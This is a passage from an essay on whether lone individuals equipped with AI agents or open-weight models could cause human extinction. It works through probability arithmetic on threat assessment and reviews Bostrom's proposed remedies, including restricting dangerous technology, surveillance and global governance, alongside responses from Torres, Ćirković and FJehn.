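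A solitary AI developer may still be unable to end humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman judged in 2023 that the likelihood of terrorists causing harm on that scale was "extremely low" in the near to medium term. They thought that unleashing a superintelligence, taking over a nuclear arsenal or creating a pathogen able to kill everyone would each require extremely high levels of knowledge. They wrote before capable AI agents existed, so their argument from scarce knowledge is weaker now. But knowledge isn't the only obstacle. In Sandberg and Nelson's model of a biological catastrophe, as described by FJehn, an attacker has to succeed at a series of steps, from the first idea through testing and avoiding arrest to spreading the harm worldwide. People with few resources are more numerous, but they are so likely to fail at some step that most of the risk comes from the few with a powerful institution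 behind them. An AI agent might help with reading and planning, but it would help less with steps that require a laboratory, money or other people.

FJehn concludes that it seems far-fetched that an isolated person could destroy the world today. That is probably right, but it could change quickly. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability, companies and governments might have only four to eight months before an open-weight model had it too, assuming someone chose to release one.

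### The arithmetic of a single miss

Suppose ten people try to end humanity over some period, and threat assessment has an 80 percent chance of stopping each one. These numbers are invented, and 80 percent is generous given how many warning signs would be missing. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, which leaves an 89 percent chance that at least one gets through. Even if the chance of stopping each attempt were 95 percent, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 40 percent. To bring that below 10 percent, assessors would have to stop about 99 of every 100 attempts.

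Preventing four out of five school shootings would be a great success for police, because each one prevented saves lives whatever happens elsewhere. With extinction, a single failure would kill everyone the earlier successes had saved. Torres applies the same reasoning to accidents. If 500 people each had a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by mistake, the chance that at least one of them would press it within a decade would be 99 percent.

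These results are alarming only if an attempt that nobody stops is likely to succeed. An attempt by a person working alone almost certainly isn't. If one unstopped attempt in a thousand would succeed, the chance of a catastrophe in the 80 percent case falls from 89 percent to about 0.2 percent.

| Chance that an unstopped attempt succeeds | Assessors stop 80% of attempts | Assessors stop 95% of attempts |
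|---|---|---|
| Certain | 89% | 40% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.05% |

Capability therefore matters as much as detection. Improving detection from 80 to 95 percent would, at best, cut the risk to a quarter. If a change in technology raised an unstopped attempt's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in ten, the risk would grow almost a hundredfold, and no plausible improvement in threat assessment could make up for that. Even 0.2 percent would be a serious risk when everyone's life is at stake, but the one-in-a-thousand figure is as much a guess as the others.

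The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If assessors miss one developer because he runs an open-weight model and talks to nobody, they will probably miss the next one who does the same. The chance that at least one attempt gets through would then be lower than 89 percent, because the misses would cluster. But assessors would still miss two attempts in ten on average, so the 0.2 percent would hardly change.

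### Alternatives to finding the person

Bostrom doubts that present methods could reliably find every member of the apocalyptic residual. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or gray (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In his best-known hypothetical example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would do it, and no threat of punishment would deter them all. By "devastation" he means harm at least as severe as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a comparable economic collapse, which is well short of extinction.

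He considers four ways out. Society could restrict dangerous technology, change what people want, build extremely effective preventive policing, or create strong global governance.

He thinks a general halt to invention is unrealistic and would itself be a disaster. It might be possible to slow particular dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. The obvious way to apply this to solitary developers is to keep a model's parameters private if testing shows that it could help one person kill very large numbers of people. Every harmless user would lose access too. The restriction would have to come before release, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

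Bostrom sees less promise in changing what people want. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the number of willing attackers, would reduce the risk from very easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows how powerful a new technology would be. It might let one person kill a million people, a billion or everybody, so devastating civilization might take one attacker or many thousands. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents the disaster only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one, which is unlikely when the possibilities span several powers of ten.

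Ćirković, an astronomer who replied to Bostrom, proposes to shrink the residual anyway, through deradicalization, and to map future technologies so that the dangerous ones can be identified in advance. Deradicalization looks more useful in late 2026, while the tools are still weak, than in Bostrom's scenario. If only ten people are trying and each is very unlikely to succeed, persuading five of them to give up halves the risk, from about 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. If any unstopped attempt were certain to succeed, persuading the same five would cut the risk only from 89 percent to 67 percent.

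Bostrom explores preventive policing further than any other option. In one scenario, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems analyze the recordings, and an officer looks at anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. Such a system could find a solitary developer even if he didn't use a company's model, because officers could see what he typed. It would also subject billions of people to constant surveillance, and its operators would still have to distinguish a murderous project from a hobby. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help despots stay in power, and he does not say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

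He also considers locking up anyone who seems more than 1 percent likely to attempt to destroy a city. He thinks the public might accept this once a few cities had been destroyed, even if it meant imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. For threat assessors today, a 1 percent chance would justify only inquiries and perhaps an offer of help. A government might go as far as he describes if it came to believe that a single miss could kill everyone, so it matters whether that belief is true.

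Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, doubts that surveillance would be enough, because the technologies that make individuals more destructive also weaken the state's ability to enforce its laws. The only plausible solution Torres saw at the time was a world government run by a friendly superintelligence. That would first require a reliable way to make such a system benefit people, so it doesn't help anyone dealing with a dangerous developer now.

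Bostrom's fourth option, global governance, matters because one country that failed to police its own citizens could endanger all the others. Open-weight models pose the same problem, since people almost anywhere can download a model released in one country.

Other researchers think that the debate pays too much attention to individuals. FJehn argues that most of the danger comes from a few governments and companies, which have the resources to create catastrophic technologies and commercial or military reasons to do so. Torres now wants to combine the two approaches. They are hard to separate for solitary developers, because what one person can do with an open-weight model depends on what a company decided to release. If the company withholds a model that could help someone kill on a large scale, this protects people even from a developer who has told nobody what he wants.
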